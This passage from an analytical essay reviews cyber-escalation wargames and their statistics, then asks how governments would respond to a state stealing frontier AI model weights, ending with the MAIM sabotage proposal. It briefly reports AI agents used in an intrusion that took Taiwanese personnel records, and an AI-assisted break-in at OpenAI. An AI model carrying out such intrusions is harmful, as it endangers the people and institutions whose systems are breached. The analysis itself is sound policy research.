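Schneider suggests several reasons for the restraint. The United States may not need to hack because its economic and military power gives it better options, in which case weaker states may behave differently. Hacks may also fail to produce the gut reaction that a physical threat does, which should be true of people everywhere. Finally, players may have treated cyber attacks as something like nuclear weapons. Many said they held back because hacking could "lead to nuclear war". If that was the main reason, their restraint depended on believing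 warnings that hacking could escalate, and leaders who stop believing those warnings might hack more freely.

The remaining game shows how much can depend on one person. Its leading player hacked domestic and military targets early, then launched a large conventional offensive, a strategy Schneider calls "escalate to dominate".

Benjamin Jensen and David Banks describe similar caution in The Monkey Cage (2018). In their game "Island Intercept", military officers and students played China or the United States in a dispute over the South China Sea. Players often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations, and those playing China preferred to spy and wait. When the researchers put a version of the scenario to 800 people online, 18% chose offensive cyber operations. Jensen and Banks conclude that cyber operations may moderate crises. The game shows that players were reluctant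 to use offensive cyber operations, but they used them too rarely for it to show how those operations affect a crisis.

*A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022) gives better evidence on that point, from a later series of crisis games that more than 500 people played over two years. Players paid more attention to cyber operations than in the past, but the operations had little influence on how violent the crises became. Before war broke out, players mainly used them alongside diplomacy to shape the public story. Once war had begun, they used them to support military operations. The wars in Ukraine and Iran followed a similar pattern.

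None of these games centred on a cyber attack that kills Americans. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, confronted policymakers with one. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, concludes that the policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. If so, the restraint in other games probably came more from the players' caution on the day than from settled policy, and a bolder leader could abandon it.

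### Making successful deterrence visible

A threat that works is hard to study. If Red threatens to retaliate for a blackout and Blue leaves Red's power grid alone, nobody can tell whether Blue had planned to attack it. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, describe a game called Tantalus that gets round this problem through the order of its turns:

1. Each player chooses an action, such as a cyber attack on a particular rival.
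2. Players see any threats that their rivals have made against them.
3. A player whose planned action matches a threat may change it.
4. The game carries out the actions.

The researchers collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players. If a player plans an attack and drops it after a threat, the researchers can count that as a success for deterrence.

*Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space* (Kelvin, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules of an early version of the game. Three countries compete for points and can either invest in themselves or attack one another with conventional, cyber or nuclear weapons. Cyber attacks vary more in their effects than conventional ones, and the victims of some attacks learn who was responsible only several rounds later. A player must use resources to make a threat, but gains an advantage in hitting back if the rival defies it.

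Threats deterred planned cyber attacks about as well as planned conventional ones. Yet players made far fewer threats when they expected to be hacked than when they expected a physical attack, as if they regarded hacking as inevitable. Threats to hack were less effective than threats to use nuclear weapons. That last result is hard to interpret because the game's rules make cyber attacks less damaging than nuclear ones, which may be the only reason players feared them less.

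A few of the players whose changes of plan were counted as successes may also have changed their minds without a threat. Only players who received a relevant threat had a chance to change their plans, so threats in general could look more effective than they were. This shouldn't much affect the comparison between cyber and conventional attacks.

Booth and Reddie recommend that governments try harder to deter cyber operations, arguing that they are neglecting a tool that works. But a government that makes more threats will sometimes have to carry them out or back down in public. Tantalus players were resigned to being hacked, which resembles the tolerance that doubters see in real governments. More threats could weaken that tolerance even while preventing some attacks.

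### A game about nuclear command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports the results of a game its authors ran from 2018 to 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. The Hoover Institution's page shows that this game and the 500-player study of violence belong to the same series, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence.

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country and divided up jobs such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser. Its rival was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. Over about three hours, most teams dealt with two crises:

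- In the uprising scenario, the rival stirs up a revolt in a border region that belongs to the team's country, sends in security forces and announces that it now rules the region. It says that it will defend this claim by any means, including nuclear weapons.
- In the invasion scenario, the rival has invaded the team's country and mobilised its nuclear forces, and is considering using them first.

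The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Teams had an exploit that could cut off the rival's ability to launch nuclear weapons, a vulnerability to the same kind of exploit held by the rival, both, or neither. The handouts used nearly identical language for the exploit and the vulnerability. In both cases the attack had a high probability of success, its effect would last for an unknown time, and it would be fairly hard to trace.

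Each team wrote a plan and chose actions from a list of 16, which included a nuclear attack, a nuclear alert and a cyber attack on nuclear command systems. Each player then explained their choices in a survey.

The design tests three competing theories. If fear makes states strike first, teams with only a vulnerability should use nuclear weapons most. If uncertainty makes states careful, those teams should use them least. If overconfidence is the danger, teams with an exploit should be the most aggressive.

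### What the teams did

No team used nuclear weapons in the uprising scenario. Most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves, and a third put their nuclear forces on alert. In the invasion scenario, 85% of teams launched air attacks, 81% put nuclear forces on alert and 9% used nuclear weapons.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert (uprising) | Hacked the rival's nuclear command (uprising) | Hacked the rival's nuclear command (invasion) | Used nuclear weapons (invasion) |
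|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as often as exploit-only teams | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not reported | Just over 30% of all teams without an exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not reported | Just over 30% of all teams without an exploit | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. In the invasion scenario, almost 90% of teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert, which implies that about three-quarters of the others did. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert. If fear of a disabling hack made governments ready their missiles, we would expect the opposite.

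In the uprising scenario, teams that could be hacked themselves used their exploit only about half as often as teams with no vulnerability. In the invasion scenario, that difference disappeared. The prospect of retaliation in kind seems to have deterred some teams in the milder crisis but not in the severe one. This roughly matches Healey and Jervis's Escalation Inversion, which predicts that the temptation to hack first grows as war approaches. But the order of play may also explain the change, because every team that played both scenarios played the uprising first, and many players said they had been saving the exploit for later.

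The most surprising result is that just over 30% of teams without an exploit planned to hack the rival's nuclear command, although their handout said they had no access to it. The researchers take this as a sign that people assume such attacks work. That is plausible, particularly for teams that built their whole strategy around the attack. But the response form listed a cyber attack on nuclear command as a tick-box option, which must have given some players the idea.

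### From a hack to a counterforce campaign

Teams that could disable their rival's nuclear weapons were more likely to use their own, and their written plans show how this happens. The exploit apparently leaves the rival unable to retaliate, but nobody knows for how long. The team therefore wants to use aircraft or special forces to destroy the rival's weapons before they work again, and it puts its own nuclear forces on alert in case the rival retaliates. A few teams went further and used or threatened nuclear weapons. One planned to hack its rival's nuclear command and give the rival three hours to withdraw or face a nuclear attack.

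The most common reason players gave for using the exploit was to limit the rival's ability to launch. Many also considered hacking less escalatory than the alternatives because it was covert and harder to trace. The Naval War College players had feared that hacking might lead to nuclear war. These players were less worried about that, even though their target was far more dangerous.

In the invasion scenario, 43 of 97 teams explicitly described a counterforce campaign, meaning an attack on the rival's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 planned to use a cyber attack alone and 19 planned to combine one with other kinds of attack. Only 4 planned to attack the forces without hacking them, and the organisers had given none of those teams an exploit.

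Teams that planned to hack also tended to plan other counterforce attacks, but this doesn't prove that one led to the other. The organisers didn't randomly assign teams to hack, and some that chose to had invented their exploit instead of receiving one. A fairer test is whether teams given an exploit planned more physical attacks on nuclear forces than teams that weren't. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports that teams with only an exploit were more likely to choose air or naval counterforce strikes, but it gives no breakdown.

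Attacking on the strength of an exploit would be dangerous even if the exploit were fairly reliable. Suppose a cabinet takes "high probability of success" to mean 90%. If it then bombs the rival's missile bases, it accepts a 1 in 10 chance that the rival can still launch, when the rival has most reason to. Gartzke and Lindsay fear this overconfidence from a state with a secret advantage.

The researchers therefore recommend that states build more backup routes into their command systems, which would leave an attacker less confident.

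### What fear did instead

Teams that knew they were vulnerable didn't rush to use nuclear weapons. No team cited fear of being hacked as a reason for a nuclear attack in its plan. On teams with only a vulnerability, 60% of players in the uprising scenario and 48% in the invasion scenario said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use.

Some of this was caution, but some players thought they had no choice. One wrote that the team doubted it could use its nuclear weapons because of the rival's exploit. A government that thinks its missiles are already useless won't see a first strike as an option. The worriers' argument is about a government whose missiles still work but may soon be disabled. The handout described that situation, since the rival had not yet used its exploit, but some players evidently thought their system was already compromised. Others planned to repair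 the flaw even though nobody knew how. Both groups had less reason to launch early than the worriers assume.

Fear led some teams to hack first. One team, which had an exploit against its rival's command system and a vulnerability in its own, reasoned that its own system must be compromised, so it would hack the rival's to gain time. If the rival reasoned the same way, each side would be attacking the other's nuclear command system before either had fired a nuclear weapon.

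Many vulnerable teams also delegated launch authority to local commanders or automated it, so that a hack cutting the president's link to the missiles would not prevent a launch. Some wanted to tell the rival about the change so that it would lose confidence in its exploit. These are sensible responses to the threat of a disabling attack, but delegation and automation remove the safeguard that keeps nuclear weapons from being launched without the president's authority.

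In the uprising scenario, the milder of the two, one team ordered lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under such an order, a hack that killed nobody, or an equipment failure that a commander mistook for a hack, could lead to a nuclear launch. Another team planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch if the country was losing the war.

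*Hacking Nuclear Stability* doesn't count how many teams did this, so we can't tell how much more common it was among vulnerable teams. But the plans are good evidence that people under this kind of pressure will think of delegation and that some will accept it quickly.

### How much eight teams can prove

The percentages for nuclear use rest on very few teams. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives the size of each group in the invasion scenario, from which we can recover the number of teams and calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result:

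| What the team had | Teams that used nuclear weapons | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 5 of 24 | 7% to 42% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 3 of 26 | 2% to 30% |
| Vulnerability only | 0 of 23 | 0% to 15% |
| Neither | 0 of 24 | 0% to 14% |

(The earlier 3 ÷ *n* rule would give 13% for 0 of 23. It is slightly lower because it allows for error in one direction only.)

All four intervals overlap, but combining the groups gives a clearer answer. Fifty teams had an exploit and 47 didn't. If the exploit made no difference, the eight teams that used nuclear weapons would be a random selection from the 97, and the chance that all eight happened to have an exploit would be:

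(50 ÷ 97) × (49 ÷ 96) × … × (43 ÷ 90) ≈ 0.4%

The figure rises to about 0.6% if we include the equally striking opposite result, in which all eight teams lacked an exploit, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain. Having an exploit raised nuclear use from 0% to 16%, but the data fit a true increase of anywhere from about 5 to 29 percentage points.

The published overall rate of 9% across 97 teams means nine teams used nuclear weapons, but the rates for the separate groups add up to eight. The ninth team presumably had an exploit too, since, according to the article, no team without one used nuclear weapons. Even if it didn't, a gap this large between teams with and without exploits would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

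The evidence from the other comparisons is weaker. Teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons about twice as often as teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 46% of the time, so we can't say that being vulnerable made teams with an exploit more careful with nuclear weapons. In the uprising scenario, 39% of teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert, compared with 28% of teams without one. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 20% of the time.

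The evidence against first strikes driven by fear is also weaker than it looks. If fear led 1 in 20 vulnerable cabinets to launch nuclear weapons, the chance of seeing no launches among 23 teams would still be 0.95²³, or about 31%. The game makes it unlikely that such fear usually leads to nuclear war, but it doesn't rule out a 5% chance, which would be a grave risk in a real crisis.

### No opponent and no misread intrusion

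Schneider told the Hoover Institution that a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Her nuclear game had few consequences. Each team made one plan per scenario, nobody played the rival, and the teams never learned what their plans would have led to. This made the 115 teams easy to compare, but the game ended at the point where escalation usually begins. If a team hacked the rival's nuclear command, bombed its missile bases and put its own missiles on alert, a real rival would have to decide within minutes what those moves meant.

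The lack of an opponent matters most for Gartzke and Lindsay's theory, in which a secret exploit makes one side bolder while the other, unaware of it, stands firm. The game supports the claim that an exploit emboldens the side that holds it, but it couldn't test whether the other side stands firm, because no team had a hidden weakness and a live rival trying to exploit it.

The game also left out the misunderstandings that concern Acton. The handouts stated the rival's capabilities as fact, so players never had to decide whether malware was there to spy or to attack, which country had planted it, or whether it had spread from a conventional network by accident. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports that players showed restraint because they were uncertain how well a known weapon would work and how long its effect would last. Uncertainty about what an intruder wants might affect people differently.

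In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider says she had expected uncertainty to be the main route to war. In her games, however, uncertainty confused players and slowed them down, while having cyber capabilities made them more confident. She now considers deliberate escalation more likely, partly because history offers few examples of wars that began inadvertently or by accident. The games are a good reason to worry more about confident attackers than people used to, but a weaker reason to worry less about misreadings, because they didn't simulate them.

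The game also did not include a weak state facing a strong one. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* suggests that a slight worry about its command system might be enough to make a small nuclear power such as North Korea strike first. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows a first strike if the country judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming. The players' country, by contrast, was as strong as its rival and had nuclear weapons on several kinds of platform, which made it much harder to disarm. When the researchers asked how a stronger or weaker rival would have changed players' plans, at least 40% said they would have used more cyber operations in either case.

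Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* extends this work with a later game in which each team has two moves. One set of experiments varies the structure of the early-warning network, and another varies the vulnerabilities in the nuclear platforms. The first set could test part of Schneider's table of network designs, whose predictions have little supporting evidence so far.

### Whether players behave like leaders

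Just over half of the nuclear game's players were senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience, 16% had nuclear expertise, and others were students. About 71% were American. Nuclear expertise made no clear difference to whether teams used nuclear weapons. Six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used them, as did three of the 49 without one, a gap that could easily be chance. Inexperienced players alone do not appear to have been responsible for the nuclear attacks.

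A bigger problem is that nobody dies in a wargame, so the game may exaggerate the effect of having an exploit. Imaginary stakes would matter little for the comparison if they made teams with and without an exploit more reckless by the same amount. But they could affect teams with an exploit more, because using one against a nuclear power is a gamble, and a gamble is more attractive when nothing real can be lost. A president who would lose real cities if the code failed might demand far more proof that it works.

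The strength of the exploit adds to this concern. The researchers made it more effective than a real one is likely to be, and say that such a capability would be plausible only against a highly centralised command system with few backups. They reasoned that if even this exploit had no effect on players, weaker ones wouldn't either. But they did find an effect, so the game is evidence of what people might do with an extremely good exploit that they trust, and much weaker evidence of what they would do with the less reliable ones that real hackers can usually offer.

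Some features of the game make it more credible than a survey. Players had hours to think and had to persuade one another. One player who pushed for using nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the cabinet. Players also paid closer attention than survey respondents. When the researchers compared an online version of the game with a survey using the same scenario, 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of survey respondents.

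An earlier game showed that the choice of method can change the result. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, tested whether having smaller or more specialised nuclear weapons makes people more likely to use nuclear weapons at all. It did in their surveys, but the effect was smaller in 425 games of SIGNAL, a three-player wargame, and Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, describe the remaining effect as statistically insignificant. SIGNAL let players respond to one another over several rounds, which may have made them more realistic about the consequences. But many of them were paid online workers or members of a university's research participant pool, so the game isn't obviously a better guide than the surveys to how presidents would behave.

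Tantalus has a similar weakness, since Sandia National Laboratories invited anyone to join the study through a website. The Naval War College games had the most realistic players but only six sessions, while the games with hundreds of sessions used more ordinary players. Reinhardt and his co-authors list how to validate wargames as an open question. Until somebody answers it, the nuclear game's 21% shouldn't go into any estimate of the risk of nuclear war. The direction of that game's result, that a trusted exploit makes people bolder, is more likely to hold for real leaders because it comes from comparing similar teams in the same crisis.

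## Whether the evidence carries over to the theft of AI model weights

As of 5 December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Any forecast of how the victim's government would respond therefore has to start from other operations. Copying weights is espionage, and governments have tolerated a great deal of espionage. They might not tolerate the theft of weights if they believed those weights would decide which country is more powerful.

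### Why the lack of a confirmed theft proves little

A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may notice nothing. Developers' defences also can't rule out a theft. Security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, this means that both companies can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop a government's hackers. Anthropic objects that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems, but its own August risk report put state hackers who use previously unknown vulnerabilities "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

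Much weaker attackers have had some success. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. But breaking into a company's network doesn't necessarily give attackers access to its model weights.

An example with invented numbers shows how little the silence tells us. Suppose there was a 20% chance that some state had stolen frontier weights, that a developer would notice such a theft 30% of the time, and that half of the thefts it noticed would become public. Only 15% of thefts would then make the news. Having heard of none, we should lower our estimate to:

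(0.20 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80) ≈ 18%

### Earlier thefts of technology

China's theft of American weapons designs is probably the closest precedent, because the victims were mostly private companies and the secrets mattered to the military balance. Between 2008 and 2014 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, helped two hackers in China choose which files to steal from American defence companies. The files covered the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. An American judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison in 2016.

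In May 2014, the United States also charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies such as Westinghouse and US Steel. China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in protest, and none of the five has stood trial.

In September 2015, after American newspapers reported that the United States was preparing sanctions, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. The security company FireEye recorded a sharp fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The threat of sanctions may have persuaded China to negotiate, but the thefts didn't end, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

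The 2015 agreement would be hard to apply to model weights because it depends on the thief's purpose and doesn't cover spying for national security. A model that writes software for a company can also help an army look for vulnerabilities, so the United States could call a theft commercial while China, if it admitted the theft, could call it ordinary intelligence work.

More recent responses have also been mild. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized domains used by a Chinese hacking contractor whose clients included China's army and Ministry of State Security. Lee (2026) writes in *Dark models* that the group had operated since 2018 and had broken into US Department of Energy laboratories in September 2024. Lee also describes a July 2026 intrusion into Taiwan's government in which up to eight AI agents took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days and then turned to the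 nuclear safety agency. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was responsible.

The best-known theft of AI secrets involved an insider and no hacking. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two China-based companies. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later threw out the economic espionage charges, a decision the Justice Department is appealing, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison.

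In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's Chinese start-up and four companies connected to it. The sanctions freeze any property the companies have under American jurisdiction, bar Americans from making significant investments in them and cut them off from dollar banking (OFAC, *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations*, 2026). They are severe for a start-up, but they came more than two and a half years after the charges. China promised "necessary measures" in reply but didn't specify them.

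None of these thefts led to military force. They are good evidence about how a government first responds to stolen technology, but the comparison with weights is limited because a thief can use weights sooner than designs. A country that steals the plans of a fighter still has to spend years learning to build it, which gives the victim time to adapt, but it can use a stolen model as soon as it has enough chips.

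### The dispute over distillation

Townsend (2026) notes in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that distillation produces a different model from the one it learns from. A distiller can learn only from models it can access as a customer, but a thief might take the weights of a model the developer had never released. A thief with the weights could also try to remove the model's safeguards.

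In an advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of words) from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly went through cloud providers, resellers and grey-market proxies called "transfer stations", which helped them get around the developers' geographic restrictions. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

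The advisory accuses the companies of breaking terms of use, not of copying weights. It says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaign but doesn't blame the government for it. It also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. This may be a drafting error, but the agencies would need to be more careful in an accusation meant to justify serious retaliation.

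China rejected the charge the next day, and its foreign ministry called it unfounded. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) noted that AI was still expected to come up in talks between Trump and Xi later that month. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American developers use too. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to act against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

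Several American measures followed, and it would be easy to read them all as punishment for distillation. That would be a mistake:

- On 19 October the government made public a ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, presents it against the background of the distillation complaints. But the order dated from late July, more than a month before the advisory (TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*).
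- The sanctions announced the same day concerned Ding's theft from Google.
- In mid-November the Commerce Department restricted the supply of advanced chips to data centres abroad, including in five countries that now need licences (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) explains.

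The chip rule is the most plausible response, since it makes training any model harder for the accused companies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats it as part of a wider clampdown, in which American AI companies are also restricting their Chinese rivals. But Washington had reasons to close this loophole even without any distillation.

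To avoid friction with Beijing, the Trump administration has also delayed putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. An interagency panel had approved the listings by June (Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). China has left room for talks too. Its commerce ministry's statement on the DeepSeek ban and the Ding sanctions urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue mechanism (Xinhua (2026), *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*).

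So both governments have treated distillation as a trade dispute, even though American intelligence agencies consider it a threat to the country's technological lead. This is some evidence that the two governments would treat weight theft the same way, but it isn't strong, because distillation needs no break-in, produces a weaker copy and leaves plenty of room to argue about whether anyone did anything wrong.

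### How weight theft compares with other operations

The table compares weight theft with three kinds of operation that appear in the research on escalation. The entries for weight theft are judgements, because there is no known case to measure.

| | Theft of frontier weights | Espionage (SolarWinds) | Sabotage (NotPetya) | Intrusion into nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lethality** | None directly | None | None known | None directly, but a mistaken response could kill millions |
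| **Visibility** | Hidden unless someone reveals it | Hidden until a victim revealed it | Obvious at once | Hidden, and the victim would probably keep it so |
| **Speed of attribution** | Probably weeks or months | Four months to formal blame | Eight months to formal blame | Perhaps too slow for the crisis |
| **Reversibility** | The copy can't be recalled, though it becomes outdated | The same | Victims can mostly rebuild | The victim can repair it if it finds the flaw in time |
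| **Perceived stakes** | Anywhere from lost profits to the balance of power | Government and company secrets | Money and services | Ability to retaliate in a nuclear war |
| **Time pressure** | Low, unless the victim hopes to stop the thief from using the copy | Low | Moderate, while the damage spreads | Extreme in a crisis |
| **Private victim?** | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No |

Weight theft matches ordinary espionage in most rows of the table. It differs mainly in its perceived stakes, and possibly in time pressure. People who worry about escalation think these are the conditions that lead governments to take risks.

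### Which findings carry over

The muted response to espionage should carry over best to weight theft. About 264 of the 433 operations in the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset were espionage. If none of them provoked military force, the upper limit on the risk is about 1.1% per operation. But most of them took things much less valuable than a frontier model. If only five were comparable, the record would be consistent with a risk as high as 45%. The low rate for espionage in general is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk from weight theft, but it doesn't measure that risk directly.

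Some of that tolerance comes from habit. On a visit in July 2026, Lee kept hearing people mention, without much alarm, that Taiwan's government networks had faced 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day in 2024. But officials would have no routine response to the first confirmed theft of frontier weights.

Stealing model weights does not itself kill anyone, which should also limit calls for retaliation, because survey respondents want much harsher retaliation when a hack kills people. But if someone later used the stolen model to carry out a lethal attack, the public might hold the original thief responsible.

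Those who doubt that cyber operations cause escalation argue that a government can avoid a confrontation by keeping quiet about an intrusion. That would be harder with stolen model weights, because a private company would probably discover the theft. American securities rules normally require a listed company to disclose a breach within four business days of judging it important to investors, although the attorney general can allow a delay for national security. An employee could also tell a newspaper. A president who wanted time to think might then have to respond in public before investigators were sure who was responsible.

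The claim that hacking does only brief damage applies poorly to stolen weights. Engineers can restore power after a cyberattack causes a blackout, but a developer can't undo the copying of a file. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded and shared them. A government that stole weights would presumably guard its copy better against other thieves, but that wouldn't help the original owner.

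Still, the harm from a theft need not be permanent, even if the thief keeps the weights forever. If Red's best model is eight months behind Blue's, stealing Blue's weights saves Red roughly eight months, and Blue can then train something better. The harm would last much longer if Red used the stolen model to speed up its own research and kept pace from then on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about progress towards AI systems that improve themselves, and a single theft matters more as such systems become more plausible.

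Blue can also reduce the value of the stolen copy without attacking it, by tightening chip controls. Running a large model for many users, or as thousands of agents, takes a lot of chips, so tighter controls would limit what Red could do with the weights. This response is stronger than an indictment and much safer than force. The United States did not have this option after SolarWinds, because Russia needed no scarce American hardware to read stolen emails.

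The doubters argue that attackers hold back partly because an intelligence service tends to lose its access when it sabotages a system. This reason hardly applies to weight theft, since a service can copy weights without revealing its access and then return for the next model. We should therefore expect states to attempt weight theft far more readily than sabotage, even if they fear retaliation equally in both cases.

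The worriers' arguments also carry over unevenly. A government that finds an intruder near its nuclear command system may fear losing its missiles within hours. A government that learns of stolen weights has usually already suffered the loss, and launching an attack won't undo it. It would have reason to hurry only if it thought it could still interrupt the transfer or stop the thief from using the copy, for example by sabotaging or deleting it.

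Gartzke and Lindsay's argument about hidden advantages fits model theft better. If Red secretly has Blue's best model, Blue will overestimate its lead and may stand firm in a crisis when it would otherwise have compromised. But Red can correct this mistake more credibly than it could with a nuclear exploit, because Blue could patch the vulnerability as soon as Red described it. Red can demonstrate a stolen model and keep using it, although it would lose its access to Blue's network and invite sanctions.

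### A trade-secrets dispute or a security crisis

Past cases support the view that stolen weights would lead to another trade-secrets dispute, since the United States has so far responded to stolen technology with legal, diplomatic and economic measures. The United States and China also have a large relationship to protect, and that was enough to delay the blacklisting of DeepSeek. Under the usual reading of international law, copying a file isn't an armed attack, so it wouldn't give the victim the right to respond with force.

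Those who expect a security crisis reply that leaders did not think anything taken in those thefts would settle the competition between the two countries. Some American officials now talk about AI that way. Chen and Li quote the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". If leaders believe that, they will judge a stolen model by the future power it might give the thief, and the mild response to SolarWinds will be a poor guide to how they react.

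The security argument is that a state that expects to grow weaker may prefer fighting now to accepting a worse bargain later. Suppose Red and Blue dispute something worth 100 to Blue. Blue would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 50% chance once Red uses the stolen model militarily. If Blue waits, it can expect a settlement worth about 50. If a war today would do damage worth 30 to Blue, fighting is worth 70 − 30 = 40, and Blue should wait. If the damage would be only 10, fighting is worth 60, and Blue has a reason to strike.

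A war between nuclear powers could do far more harm than losing whatever is in dispute, so this logic rarely makes a deliberate war attractive, even after a large shift in power. It does make smaller steps more attractive, such as cutting off chips or sabotaging the thief's data centres, and those could provoke responses. The logic also applies only if Blue believes that the theft will shift the balance of power substantially. Officials who say that everything depends on AI may not act on that belief. For example, the administration Bessent serves had held off blacklisting DeepSeek only three months earlier.

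No incident dataset, survey or wargame described so far covers a theft that the victim believes will shift the balance of power. The closest historical case is the Soviet theft of atomic bomb designs, which was done through spies rather than hacking. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, passed designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States and Britain prosecuted spies, and the United States began to build the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon. It did not attack the Soviet Union, although it still had far more bombs and some Americans argued for a preventive war.

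This is encouraging, because the stolen secret mattered more than almost anything a state has taken since. But Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, after the Soviet test, when the United States could no longer prevent the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The theft had only sped up what Soviet physicists would have done anyway. A government that discovered a weight theft within days, and thought it had a few weeks before the thief could run the model at scale, would be tempted to act in that time, which Washington had no similar reason to do in 1950.

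If a theft were confirmed in peacetime, the United States would most likely respond as it has before but on a larger scale, with indictments, sanctions and tighter chip controls, and perhaps some retaliatory hacking. Military force seems unlikely, but the evidence can't put a useful upper limit on the risk. The risk would be higher if the theft were discovered during a confrontation over Taiwan, when American leaders might suspect that China had taken the model to use in a coming war.

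## Sabotaging AI projects and recovering stolen weights

After a theft of model weights, the victim's government could attack the thief's computers to delete the copy or stop it from running. A government that fears a rival's AI project could also sabotage it even if nothing had been stolen. Both are cyber attacks rather than espionage, so states' long record of tolerating spying is a much weaker guide to how the target would respond.

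### The proposal to deter by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will sabotage one another's AI projects. It concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might be able to dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. The paper argues that rivals would therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and that expecting this would deter a state from making a bid for dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

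Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) rests on the threat to act first, unlike mutual assured destruction, which rests on the threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The proposal includes a ladder of escalation that rises from spying and covert sabotage, through open cyber attacks and air strikes on data centres, to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, and the deletion of code one rung higher. Copying weights damages nothing, but an unnamed commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* points out that theft serves the same purpose as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals.

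*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of this kind may arise by default. Whether it would keep the peace depends on whether rivals can see dangerous progress, whether they can sabotage it, and whether others will believe their threats to do so.

### Can rivals see dangerous progress?

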